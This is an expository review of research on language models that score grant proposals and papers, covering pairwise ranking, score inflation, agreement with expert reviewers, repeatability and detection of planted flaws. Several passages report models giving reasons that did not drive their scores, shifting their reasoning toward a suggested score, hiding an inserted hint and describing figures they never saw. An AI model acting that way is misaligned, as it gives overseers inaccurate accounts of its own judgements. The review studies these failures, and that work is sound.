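Scores given one at a time are comparable only if the standard stays the same for every proposal. Many researchers think it is easier to pick the better of two proposals than to grade each one. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) adds that comparisons are less affected if the scale drifts when a funder changes the model or the prompt.

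In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare pairs of applications for experiment time at a neutron source in Tennessee. For each pair, the model had to summarise both proposals, compare them and give reasons before naming a winner or declaring a tie. N proposals make N(N - 1)/2 pairs, so 50 need 1,225 comparisons. Human reviewers could not do that many, but at the study's cost of $0.0046 per comparison, the model could do them all for less than $6.

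The Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a ranking. It gives each proposal i a positive strength s(i) and assumes that

probability that i beats j = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

A computer then looks for the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Suppose a model compares proposals A, B and C, 15 times for each pair. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times, and A beats C 12 times, so A has 22 wins, B has 15 and C has 8. The method starts with equal strengths of 1/3 and repeatedly applies the rule

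new s(i) = wins of i / (sum over opponents j of n(i,j) / (s(i) + s(j)))

where n(i,j) is the number of times that i and j met. In the first round each opponent contributes 15/(2/3) = 22.5 to the sum, so A's new strength is 22/45 = 0.49, B's is 0.33 and C's is 0.18. After each round, the method rescales the strengths to add up to 1. They settle at 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the ranking is A, B, C.

With these strengths, A should beat B in 4/6 of their comparisons and C in 4/5, which matches the results exactly. Even if A and C had never been compared, their results against B would imply that A is four times as strong as C. A large competition can therefore compare only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

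Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of papers to rank 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. They needed fewer than 2% of the roughly 25.6 million possible pairs. The papers at the top of the ranking later averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for the papers the conference accepted. When the same model rated each paper individually instead, most ratings were 6 or 7 out of 10, and the papers it picked averaged 11.4 citations, compared with 8.6 for a random selection.

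The pairwise method had an advantage in this test, however, because it used far more computing. With 100,000 comparisons, the model reads each paper about 28 times, whereas the ratings came from three reviews per paper and a summary of them. The extra readings may explain some of the improvement.

Pairwise ranking shows which proposals are better than others but not whether any of them deserves funding. Models can also favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so each pair should ideally be compared in both orders.

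### Training on past decisions and searching the literature

A funder with enough past reviews can train a model on them. Training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its output and what the reviewers wrote or decided. The result can be a classifier, as at "la Caixa", or a model that writes full reviews. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenReviewer, a version of the small model Llama 8B trained on 79,000 expert reviews.

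This kind of training is meant to correct the vague and overly positive reviews that untrained models often write. But it can also pass on past reviewers' prejudices, as the "la Caixa" checkers feared. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) trained a model to pick the better of two papers, fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking and accepted the papers above a cut-off.

None of these methods checks whether an idea is new. A model that relies on its memory may overlook earlier work or invent references, so some evaluators search the literature first. In *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracts a paper's main claims and writes 6 to 12 search queries. A search engine finds hundreds or thousands of papers, and filters reduce them to 60 to 80. The model then compares the claims with the closest of these papers and writes a report, and the software checks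 the report's quotations against the original texts.

The result is a report on novelty rather than a score, so a reviewer or another model still has to decide how much the similarities matter. Searching also adds variation, because the same query can return different papers a month later.

### Why scores bunch at the high end

In one UKRI call with 524 proposals, Gemma 3 27B gave an average score of 4.70, compared with 4.37 from the reviewers. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.29 for the model and 0.82 for the reviewers. If the model's scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters of them would round to 5. Fractional scores and averaging matter because rounding would hide the differences between those proposals. Two other models in the study, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B, averaged even higher, at 4.97 and 5.11.

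The scores are narrowly spread partly because averaging ten runs cancels some of the random variation. Averaging doesn't explain why the scores are high, and one likely cause is that models miss weaknesses. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) compared model reviews of 98 health research outputs with reports by specialists. The model reviews covered only 20–24% of the specialists' reasons for a lower score on outputs the models had overrated, but 76–79% of the reasons for a higher score on outputs they had underrated. Most of this analysis used Llama 3.1 8B, another small model.

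Preiss and Yang also suggest that the training which turns a raw model into a helpful assistant may encourage a positive tone. Tone varies widely between models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched reviews of conference papers for phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" and found them in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by humans.

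The wording of the scale may contribute to high scores. UKRI describes a 3 as "good" and a 4 as "very good", so a competent proposal seems to fit these grades or higher ones. Experienced reviewers may know that a 4 is often too low to win a grant, but the prompt didn't include this information. The system's design also affects scores, since GPT-OSS-20B scored proposals about 1.2 points lower when it reviewed them by section than when it read them whole.

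### Rescaling to the human range

A funder can move the model's scores to the human scale by matching the average and the spread. For a model score x in the call above, the formula is

rescaled score = 4.37 + 0.82 × (x - 4.70) / 0.29

A score of 5.0 is 0.30, or 1.03 standard deviations, above the model's average. The rescaled score is the same number of human standard deviations above the human average: 4.37 + 0.82 × 1.03 = 5.22.

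Rescaling multiplies every score by the same positive number and shifts all of them by the same amount, so it doesn't change how proposals rank. It helps only if the funder wants to apply a fixed threshold or average the model's score with human ones.

Rescaled scores can also look more informative than they are. Gemma's rank correlation with the reviewers' mean scores was only about 0.26. A prediction of the reviewers' score should therefore be only about a quarter as far from the human average as the rescaled score is, which means multiplying 0.82 by 0.26 in the formula. The table shows both the rescaled score and this prediction, which treats the rank correlation as an ordinary one.

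| Gemma's score | Rescaled to the human spread | Best prediction of the reviewers' score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 3.52 | 4.15 |
| 4.7 | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| 5.0 | 5.22 | 4.59 |
| 5.3 | 6.07 | 4.81 |

The highest rescaled score is above the top of the six-point scale. The predictions are bunched even more tightly than Gemma's own scores. We should expect a narrow spread from any judge with so little information about what the reviewers will decide, so it is not in itself a fault.

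Rescaling cannot help if a model gives good and bad work nearly the same scores, because stretching them would mostly magnify noise. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) gave two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, the text of submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. The models' averages for these groups and for borderline papers were all between 7.0 and 7.2.

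### What the written reasons show

With the UKRI prompts, the model writes its assessment before the score, so the score depends partly on the text of the assessment. A different assessment can lead to a different score, but the reasons given in the assessment may not be the ones that determined the score.

Preiss and Yang tested this by adding a suggested score to the prompt. The suggestion influenced the models, although their final score matched it in only 32% of cases. When the suggestion was the specialists' own score, Llama 3.1 405B matched that score for 84% of the outputs, up from 64% without the suggestion. The reasons in the reviews also changed. Reviews tended to contain more praise and less criticism when the suggestion corrected a score that had been too low, and they put less emphasis on the work's novelty when it corrected one that had been too high. The research was the same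 in both versions, so the reasons had partly followed the suggested score.

Irrelevant labels can have a similar effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare two summaries of a text, and found that adding true labels, false labels or meaningless badges changed both the verdicts and the explanations. The effect was smaller when the model first had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score the summaries from those notes alone. A funder could require the same of a model that reviews proposals, although the researchers tested it only on summaries.

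Models invent some of the reasons they give. When Alharbi's models received only text, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen, although the prompt told them to write "not assessable" when figures were missing.

A model's stated reasons may also leave out something that affected its score. In an experiment reported in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a hint into models' hidden reasoning and then asked why their answers had left something out. The models' explanations tended not to mention the hint. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for details that change a model's decisions on job, loan and university applications but rarely appear in its stated reasoning, and found some in the hiring decisions. An applicant's university may therefore affect an assessment that never mentions it.

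A model's reason for rejecting a proposal may be true but still leave out other problems the applicant needs to fix. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied how 20 models explained refusals under fixed rules, such as those for public housing. One family had too much money and owned a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualified them. Gemma 4 12B mentioned only the money, so the family would have been refused again if they had followed its explanation. Among explanations that correctly gave at least one full reason for a refusal, 37% had this flaw. In cases with several reasons for refusal, the strongest models gave explanations that could lead to approval 92–99% of the time.

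Research funding has no such exact rules, so nobody can work out the full list of reasons for a low score. The model's comments can still be useful because a person can check them against the proposal. Experienced UKRI reviewers found most of the comments in Thorne and colleagues' study valid. But a valid criticism of the budget, for example, may have had no effect on the score. To find out, a funder would have to correct the budget, leave everything else unchanged and have the model score the revised proposal several times.

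## How closely do its scores match those of experts?

In the UKRI study, the largest comparison on grant proposals, the best of six small models agreed with reviewers slightly less than reviewers agreed with one another. On finished papers, the strongest current models agree with human reviewers at least as closely as another human reviewer does.

### The UKRI study

Thelwall and colleagues compared model scores with expert scores for 2,267 applications to four open calls from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. UKRI kept the applications on a secure system without internet access, so the researchers could use only models that run offline on fairly ordinary hardware. They tested Gemma 3, from Google, in four sizes (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) and two "reasoning" models, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B,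 which write out intermediate steps before answering. They gave all six models only the vision and approach sections, while the human reviewers saw the whole application.

Gemma 3 27B did best. The table shows its rank correlations with human scores, averaged over the four calls.

| Comparison | Reviewers | Panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B with the average human score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B with one human | 0.19 | 0.14 |
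| One human with another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The smallest Gemma did much worse, and the two reasoning models did consistently worse than Gemma 3 27B. The reasoning models were so slow that the researchers gave them only half as many prompts. This probably explains little of the gap, because Gemma did only 0.02 worse with five runs than with ten.

Gemma seems to fall much further short of the panellists than of the reviewers. This is partly because panellists have already seen the reviewers' scores. They also score only shortlisted proposals, and the narrower range of scores lowers the correlations. In one social science call, the panel scores had a standard deviation of just 0.46 on a ten-point scale, and Gemma's correlation with individual panellists was 0.08. But the panellists in that call agreed with one another at 0.23, so they were responding to something in the proposals or the reviews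 that Gemma's scores did not reflect.

Thelwall and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that converts easily into an agreement rate. If a funder used Gemma's scores to pick the better of two proposals, it would make the same choice as the reviewers' average 57–61% of the time, depending on the funding call, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### Correcting for noise in the reviewers' scores

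The correlation of 0.26 understates how well Gemma tracks reviewers' opinion, because even a perfect judge of that opinion would be expected to reach only 0.70 with the average of three UKRI reviewers. Dividing by this figure corrects for the noise:

0.263 / 0.70 = 0.38

Gemma's scores would have an estimated correlation of 0.38 with the average of an unlimited number of reviewers. Its correlation with individual reviewers, 0.186, gives the same estimate (0.186 / √0.242 = 0.38). A single human reviewer's scores would correlate with that average at √0.242 = 0.49.

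On the original scale, one reviewer's scores should have a correlation of about 0.49 × 0.70 = 0.34 with the average of three others. This is a fairer benchmark for Gemma's correlation of 0.26 than the 0.24 between individual reviewers. Using 0.24 makes Gemma look better than a human reviewer.

The correction is approximate because the number of reviewers per proposal varied, usually between two and six. It also removes only random error. If UKRI's reviewers share a prejudice, averaging any number of their scores would not remove it, and a model's scores could correlate better with theirs by reflecting the same prejudice.

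### What triage would cost

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and uses Gemma to remove some before review. We can estimate how many good proposals it would lose by treating 0.26 as an ordinary correlation between two sets of scores that follow bell curves.

The 100 proposals that reviewers would rate highest average 1.75 standard deviations above the reviewers' mean. Gemma's scores for them should therefore average 0.26 × 1.75 = 0.46 standard deviations above its own mean, with a spread of √(1 - 0.26²) = 0.97. About 32% of such scores fall below Gemma's mean, so removing the half of all proposals that Gemma scores lowest would lose about 32 of the reviewers' top 100. Removing only the lowest sixth would lose about 7.

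| Who decides what to remove | Correlation | Share of the top tenth lost if the lower half is cut | Share lost if the lowest sixth is cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery | 0 | 50% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B, top tenth by the actual reviewers' average | 0.26 | 32% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, top tenth by an unlimited number of reviewers | 0.38 | 24% | 4% |
| One human reviewer, top tenth by an unlimited number of reviewers | 0.49 | 17% | 2% |

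The losses are smaller in the third row because some proposals in the actual top tenth got there through lenient reviewers.

The "la Caixa" filter flagged about a sixth of applications in 2025, before its human checkers put some back, and CRANE rejected half. Neither funder used Gemma in this way, so the table doesn't show how many good proposals they lost. In the table, removing half of the proposals instead of a sixth saves three times as many reviews but loses more than four times as many of the reviewers' favourites. One human reviewer deciding alone would also be a poor judge of which half to remove.

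### Swedish fellowships and neutron beamlines

Two other studies compare model scores with expert scores for proposals, and their results differ widely. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, used 142 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council's 1994 competition, available under Sweden's public-records law. They scanned the printed forms, had Gemma 3 27B translate the Swedish ones into English, and checked the results by hand. Six small or medium-sized offline models then scored each application five times for its research question, its methods and the applicant's competence. The prompt repeatedly gave the year as 1994 so that the models would not penalise proposals for being out of date.

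The models' average correlation with the expert scores was 0.22. Gemma 3 27B again did best, with 0.24 on the full texts, almost the same as its result with five runs on the UKRI proposals. It reached 0.33 when given only the title and summary, though with so few applications the difference could be due to chance. For the 26 applications scored by two panels, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62. That is well above the usual agreement between individual reviewers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 0.81.

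The panels scored the applicant's record as one of three criteria, and probably also considered the host laboratory. The texts given to the models contained little about either, because the researchers had removed personal information. Some panel members may also have known the applicants, since the country is small.

Since the models did about as well without the main text, Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses" rather than evaluations. A model may have learned that reviewers tend to like certain topics and methods, which it can recognise from a summary. Such guesses can still be useful for ranking, but a funder has little reason to trust them for an unusual proposal.

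These applications also show why expert scores should not be treated as correct. They come from the competition in which, as Wennerås and Wold found in 1997, women had to be substantially more productive than men to get similar scores, so a model that matched the panels perfectly would have reproduced that bias.

Ding and colleagues report much closer agreement for applications to use three instruments at the neutron source in Tennessee. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, ranked the applications in each round by comparing them in pairs. Its rank correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and was typically around 0.6.

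The task was probably easier because all the applicants to one instrument want to do broadly similar experiments, their proposals are two pages long, and the facility's scientists have already checked that the experiments are feasible. Gemini also read each proposal dozens of times, once for every competitor. The wide range of results is partly due to chance, since a typical round had only 30 to 50 proposals for an instrument.

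The researchers' method of breaking ties also raised the correlation. They ordered proposals with the same human score by the model's ranking, and proposals with the same model score by the human ranking. If five proposals all had a human score of 4, for example, the two rankings would agree perfectly on the order of those five, although the reviewers had expressed no preference. The paper doesn't report how many ties there were, so the size of this effect is unknown. Its higher correlations, at least 0.5 in every round, were calculated after removing the 10% of proposals on which the two rankings disagreed most, which are the cases that matter most in a test of agreement.

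### Journal articles and working papers

Many more studies have tested models on finished work, because it is rarely confidential. Some of the largest use articles submitted to the UK's Research Excellence Framework. Individual articles' scores are not public, so researchers compare the model's score for an article with the average score of the department that submitted it, as *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) explains. The average is a rough substitute, since good departments also submit weaker articles. Using it could also make a model look more accurate than it is, if the model has only learned which topics strong departments work on.

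According to Sandström and Thelwall, language models' scores for articles correlate positively with experts' scores, but the correlations range from weak to moderate. They are stronger in the health, life and physical sciences than in other fields. The models in these studies usually get only the title and abstract, which isn't enough for anyone to check the methods.

Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, gave GPT-5 Pro the full text of 45 working papers in economics and other social sciences. Experts paid by The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, had already rated the papers, typically two experts to each. The model's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average. Agreement between one expert and another was 0.43, and the model's figure was 0.44 after a correction to make the two comparable.

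On this measure, GPT-5 Pro was as good as another expert. It did worse on an ordinary correlation, which gives more weight to papers with extreme ratings. Its correlation with the experts' average was 0.34, compared with 0.57 between experts. GPT-5 Pro tended to give ratings closer to the middle for papers that experts rated very high or very low. Neither comparison is precise because there were only 45 papers, and the model's training data may have included some of the papers or discussions of them.

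### Conference papers and the models of late 2026

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested models in November 2026 on papers still under review for ICLR 2027, so the outcomes were not yet known. He picked one human reviewer of each paper at random and measured how well that reviewer and the model each matched the average of the other two reviewers. The models had no web access and estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions.

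| Model | Papers | Model's correlation with two reviewers | Third reviewer's correlation with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The confidence intervals for all three differences just include zero, so the models likely did better than the third reviewer, but this is not certain. The models had a small advantage because percentiles are finer than the conference's four-point scale. When Guo reduced the percentiles to four levels, the differences stayed about the same, and the difference for Claude Opus 5.5 became statistically significant.

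GPT-6.1 Sol's agreement with conference decisions depended heavily on the form of the question. It was tested on a set of papers that ICLR 2026 had already accepted or rejected. When one accepted and one rejected paper were chosen at random, its ratings on a four-point scale favoured the accepted paper 49% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. Its percentiles favoured the accepted paper 66% of the time. The model gave nearly every paper a 2 on the four-point scale, so those ratings left out most of the differences it could detect.

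Models can also write useful reviews without giving accurate scores. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human reviewer's for 48.6% of the papers. Its comments were less often correct than the best reviewer's, but more often important and well supported.

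### Inflated scores and missed prizewinners

Studies often find that models are too generous to weak papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found this when comparing 12 models with human reviewers on 898 conference papers. Some models were generous overall. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than humans did on a ten-point scale, but GPT-5.4 scored papers from two ICLR conferences about half a point lower than humans did.

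Models overrate weak papers partly because of statistical effects. A model that gives almost everything a 5 or 6 will overrate the worst papers and underrate the best. Some papers also get low human scores because they drew unusually harsh reviewers, and a second group of humans would on average rate those papers higher too.

The latest models are often too harsh instead. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, recommended accepting 62% of 183 randomly chosen submissions, while Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, recommended accepting 10%. About 24% of all initial human reviews for the conference favoured acceptance. Yet the two versions ranked another set of papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. A funder that set a pass mark using one version could therefore reject nearly all proposals after switching to a later one, even though their ranking had changed much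 less.

Models have more trouble picking out the very best work, which matters most for prizes. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers from ICLR 2026. All three scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones. None scored papers chosen for talks significantly higher than those chosen for posters, although the human scores for the two groups clearly differed. This comparison favours the humans, because the conference used their scores to make its decisions.

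Guo also tested models on papers that had won awards at major computer science conferences, leaving out any that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol rated 16 of 20 below the acceptance line, and GPT-6 Astra 18 of 20. Both models also gave the typical award winner a percentile within a point of the typical ICLR submission's. Claude Opus 5.5 put award winners slightly higher, at a median percentile of 51 compared with 45 for ICLR submissions. Gemini 4 Argon was the only one of the four with a large gap, 77 compared with 58.

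The samples are small, and the papers that a model fails to recognise may be the less celebrated winners. Award committees are also inconsistent. In the NeurIPS experiment, the two committees agreed on only three papers for talks and spotlights. Still, a prize-giver who used either GPT model to draw up a shortlist would probably have left out most of these winners.

### Predicting results instead of opinions

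When a model and an expert disagree, measures of agreement can't show which is right. Some researchers have therefore compared model judgements with later outcomes.

Ding and colleagues checked which of the accepted neutron experiments led to publications. The model's ranking was no worse than the reviewers', as they conclude, but neither did much better than a random ranking, which would score about 0.5 on their measure. The model scored 0.48 and the reviewers 0.47 for one instrument, and the model scored 0.54 and the reviewers 0.51 for another. Rejected proposals produced no data, so the test covers only experiments that reviewers had approved.

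Results are more favourable when AI reviews are compared with citations. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, counted the problems that AI systems found in machine-learning papers from 2021 and 2022. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. This rose to 87% when a highly cited paper was paired with a rejected paper that was never published. Such pairs are much easier to judge than the close decisions a funder faces, and GPT-5.5 may have learned during training which of these papers became well known.

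Replication tests more directly whether a finding is sound. SCORE, a large programme on the credibility of social and behavioural research, had people and computers predict what would happen when other teams repeated published studies. Jones (2026) reports that people at their best predicted 76–78% of the outcomes correctly, while computers "failed miserably", though she adds that newer AI systems are doing far better. Zimmer (2026), in *The New York Times*, quotes a SCORE researcher who called the AI predictions "still not that impressive".

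Entrants in a public contest have since tried to improve on them. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that the entrants' systems gave higher scores to claims that replicated than to claims that failed, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily and the failed claims scored too high. The third round had only 41 claims. The entries were complete systems built by different teams, so these results can't be credited to any one language model.

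The test most like judging a proposal comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans researchers had registered before running their experiments and asked them to predict how large the effects would be. She used only results that became public after each model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends.

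GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, and half of the forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is an error of less than one point. But many of the true effects were small, so even a crude forecast would often be close. The table compares the average squared errors on the same papers.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
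|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

The models clearly got some information from the plans, and newer models did better, though recent gains are small. Vivalt did not collect human forecasts for these studies, so the test doesn't show how the models compare with experts.

Predicting a study's result is also different from judging whether the study deserves money. A funder may prefer a study whose result is hard to guess, and Vivalt asks what researchers gain from experiments that only confirm forecasts. The models' stated uncertainty could help identify such studies, because their errors were larger when they gave a wider range of likely results.

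### Do the results for small models apply to larger ones?

No published study appears to compare a 2026 frontier model with expert reviewers on ordinary grant proposals, mainly because proposals are confidential. Thelwall and colleagues point out that confidentiality can rule out online models and that the largest downloadable models need expensive equipment to run at a reasonable speed. The correlation of 0.26 therefore shows what a funder could achieve with a modest computer and two sections of each proposal.

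Among small models, a larger one is not always better. Gemma 3 27B did much better than the 1-billion-parameter version, but on the Swedish applications the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 did no better than Gemma 3 27B. Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier research that found medium-sized offline models scored academic work nearly as well as ChatGPT. That research predates the models Guo tested, which matched or outdid a human reviewer on conference papers.

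A frontier model given the full application would therefore probably beat 0.26 on the UKRI proposals. If it were only as good as one reviewer, it should reach about 0.34. But success with papers may not carry over fully to proposals, which have no results for a model to check.

Researchers could find out by giving the Swedish applications to a frontier model and comparing its scores with Gemma's. The applications are public documents, so this would not break a promise of confidentiality to the applicants.

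## Does it give the same work the same score twice, and does it notice flaws?

An applicant usually gets one score, so a funder needs to know how much that score would change if the model scored the same proposal again. The funder also needs to know whether the score falls when the proposal gets worse. Thorne and colleagues used real grant proposals to test how repeatable the scores of the small model GPT-OSS-20B are and how well it finds flaws.

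### Six proposals with planted flaws

Researchers took six computer science proposals written for the EPSRC between 2023 and 2025 and made altered copies, each with one planted flaw. Proposals have no correct score to test against, but experts can agree that a proposal gets worse if someone cuts the staff time from 40% of a full-time post to 1% and leaves the planned work unchanged.

The 42 planted flaws concerned the budget, timeline, team, expected impact, clarity of writing and fit with the funder's call. They included unexplained acronyms and missing evidence of a skill the project needed.

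GPT-OSS-20B reviewed each version repeatedly in three ways: in a single pass, as a council of five personas, and section by section. Three other models (Qwen3.5-35B, Nemotron 3 Nano and GLM-4.7-Flash) then decided by majority vote whether each review had criticised the planted flaw or an obvious consequence of it. A person checked 50 of these verdicts, and two of the three models agreed with that person every time.

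### How much the scores changed between runs

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. The calculation is the same as for the reliability of a single human reviewer, except that repeated runs of the model replace different reviewers. The proposals here include the altered copies.

| Design | Variance between proposals | Variance between runs | Intraclass correlation |
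|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Council of personas | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Section by section | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

If the variation follows a bell curve, a variance of 0.80 means that two single-pass scores for the same proposal differ by about one point on average, on a six-point scale. Reviewing by section reduces this to about 0.8 points. Most of its advantage, though, comes from spreading the scores of different proposals further apart.

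The council was the least reliable design and used seven to eight times as many tokens as a single pass. The average of eight single-pass scores would have a reliability of about 0.57 by the Spearman-Brown formula, so a funder would get much more reliable scores from the same computing by repeating the single pass.

These correlations would probably be higher in a real competition, because altered copies of six proposals differ less from one another than hundreds of separate applications do. They can't be compared directly with the correlation of about 0.2 between ESRC reviewers, because repeated runs of one model are more like one reviewer scoring the same proposal twice.

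A much larger test, on conference papers, gave an intermediate result. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated the titles and abstracts of 11,513 papers three times, with an intraclass correlation of 0.42. In a sample of 232 papers, averaging five runs raised the model's rank correlation with human scores from 0.40 to 0.48, a larger gain than Gemma 3 27B got from extra runs on the UKRI proposals.

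### Which flaws the reviews caught

GPT-OSS-20B's reviews caught 21% of the planted flaws overall. The rate was 29% when the model reviewed section by section and 17% with each of the other designs. It caught 41% of the flaws in fit with the call but only 6% of those in clarity. The table gives the results for each design, counting a partial detection as half.

| Planted flaw | Single pass | Council | Section by section |
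|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the call | 36% | 32% | 53% |
| Budget | 27% | 31% | 39% |
| Timeline | 21% | 14% | 27% |
| Expected impact | 5% | 4% | 32% |
| Team | 9% | 9% | 13% |
| Unclear writing | 1% | 3% | 15% |

The result for fit with the call may be too favourable. The researchers created those flaws by changing the call document, for example by adding a required theme, and left the proposals unchanged. They suspect the model had learned what a normal call looks like from the many published ones, which would make the changes easier to notice.

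The reviews never objected to the missing acronym explanations or connecting phrases. Thorne and colleagues think this is because training teaches language models to resolve ambiguity, so they fill a gap from context instead of flagging it. Though useful in an assistant, this is a weakness in a reviewer, because experienced EPSRC reviewers had named unexplained acronyms and missing background as problems in these proposals.

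But some of the planted flaws were very small, and a human reviewer might have ignored them too. The researchers did not give the altered copies to human reviewers, so there is no human detection rate to compare with 6%. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the problem extends to larger models. Nearly all of their 12 models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than human reviewers did, and GPT-5.4's share was 15 percentage points lower.

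GPT-OSS-20B's comments also tended to focus on compliance. On ethics, it raised data governance, data protection law and environmental sustainability, while the human reviewers generally confirmed that the arrangements were adequate. About 48% of its comments were negative when it reviewed section by section, compared with 17% of the human comments. The experienced reviewers who rated the comments agreed less with the model's criticisms than with its praise. A panel relying on such reviews could spend its time on minor omissions rather than on whether the project deserves public money.

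All six proposals came from one university department, the human raters worked at the same university, and only one small model wrote the reviews. The detection rates therefore apply to this system, not to current models in general.

### Planted errors in papers

Stronger models find many more errors, at least in finished papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from a wrong sign on a minor term to a claim that reversed a cited paper's conclusion. Each model received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

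| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |

The small model OpenReviewer found only 1–2% of the errors, even though it was trained on expert reviews from machine-learning conferences. It seems to have learned the style of a review from this training, but not how to find mistakes.

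A model could score well by objecting to everything, so Zubeldia and colleagues also had the models review clean copies. With the long prompt, 3% to 23% of the three models' objections were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were the least trustworthy. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 60 and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 52, so a later release is not always better at this task. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not check how many of the comments that did not identify planted errors were valid.

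Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors. A funder that repeats a review may get a steadier score but should not expect to find more errors.

Seven of the errors went undetected by every system, including two commercial review tools, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked about the omission. This fits Thorne and colleagues' explanation that models fill gaps, although the models here were much stronger than the ones they tested.

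These detection rates depend heavily on which errors the researchers plant. Litvak's first errors were so easy to spot that the models found nearly all of them, so he made them subtler. In *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5 identified 39.1% of errors that undermined a paper's main claims, even with ten guesses per paper. GPT-5.5's higher rates in the later tests suggest progress, but they can't show how much because the errors were different.

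### Flawed research plans and the order of presentation

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, came closer to the task of a grant reviewer. They turned experiments from published machine-learning papers into short research plans, then introduced a flaw in the method, typically by changing about 2% of the text. A flawed plan might call for tuning one method more carefully than its rival, making the comparison unfair. The model compared the two versions twice, once in each order, and had to choose the sounder one each time.

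Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of the comparisons, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of the 1,858 pairs. Guessing would be right in both orders for 25%. On the same pairs, Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9%, which is clear evidence of improvement.

The true error rate on ordinary flaws may be lower, because the researchers removed pairs that a group of models found easy. They also estimate, from checks by people with graduate training in the field, that about 14% of the remaining pairs did not contain a clear flaw.

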